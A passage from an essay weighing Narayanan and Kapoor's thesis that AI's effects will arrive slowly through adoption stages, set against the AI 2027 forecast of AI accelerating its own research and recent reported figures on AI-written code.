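Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* argues that a new ability has to go through several stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms start using them, and then organisations, laws and habits change around them. Work at each stage also has to wait for lessons from the later ones. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, needed only three hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any person, because a computer can play millions of games without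 hurting anyone. Self-driving cars have taken some twenty years and still have limits, because their developers have to learn from real roads.

Electricity followed the same path. Power stations were selling current to factories in the 1880s, but owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The big gains came around the 1920s, when owners gave each machine its own motor and laid out the factory to suit the work. The motors had been available for decades, but it took that long to redesign buildings and jobs.

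People have good reason to go slowly where mistakes can kill. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate when its developer tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. In some fields, faster work may not produce more of anything useful. If lawyers on both sides of a case can write twice as many documents, the judge has more to read and the case is decided no sooner.

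This is a much better reason to expect AI's abundance to arrive late than the fact that Strauss was wrong, because it identifies the obstacles. Its weakness as a forecast is that news about the technology can't disprove it. Narayanan and Kapoor write that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis, because the limits are elsewhere. They also admit that many readers find it almost tautological. The thesis therefore has to be tested in some other way. For example, a sharp rise in productivity within a few years would count against it.

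They have made a few testable predictions. One was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had beaten champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. Giving to charity is not necessarily against the donor's interests, so the prediction has not clearly failed, but it looks less plausible than it did.

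### The reply that AI will speed its own development

The main reply comes from forecasters who think AI will soon do AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors described how this might happen in *AI 2027*, a scenario published two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, summarises one of its milestones, an AI that by March 2027 programs at a superhuman level and works thirty times as fast as a person. Such systems would design better ones, which would do the next round of research even faster. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since revised their dates.

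If they are right about the mechanism, much of the argument about adoption does not apply to this stage. An AI company that uses AI to write its own code is its own customer, so it does not have to convince a hospital or satisfy a regulator. Once the resulting systems were good enough, they might also adapt themselves to existing jobs, so nobody would have to redesign the factory. If cautious firms held back, bolder ones could take their business.

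How much AI speeds up research depends heavily on what it cannot do. If AI did half of a research project ten times as fast and people did the rest at the old pace, the project would go only 1.8 times as fast, because the human half would take up nearly all the time. If AI did nine-tenths of the work, the project would go about five times as fast. Writing code thirty times as fast could therefore speed up research only a little if researchers spent most of their time waiting for experiments to finish on scarce chips. The forecasters expect AI to get past these bottlenecks, partly by choosing experiments better, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect to keep finding new ones.

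In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere near this kind of self-improvement, but that is harder to say now. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company added to its systems in May 2026, and led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. These are the company's own figures, and its own models produced the ratings behind the second. This is still well short of AI that improves itself without people, but it is a move in the direction the forecasters described. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself.

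Even then, better models would not shorten a clinical trial if it took five years to see whether a drug worked in patients. The forecasters have the stronger argument about AI companies and perhaps software generally, but Narayanan and Kapoor do about medicine, construction and government, where much of the promised abundance would have to come from. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay by one of their critics, gives a fair reason not to conclude more than this. AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but it doesn't follow that they will stay gradual or resemble those of earlier technologies.

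Slow adoption gives much less protection against harm. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their newsletter that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". The bomb came before the power station for a similar reason. It needed only one government to want it, while atomic electricity needed utilities, regulators, insurers and customers to agree on a price. Kapoor and Narayanan propose strengthening society's defences, for instance by making software easier to repair, rather than trying to keep powerful models from attackers. But a hospital that takes years to adopt a diagnostic system may take nearly as long to install software repairs.
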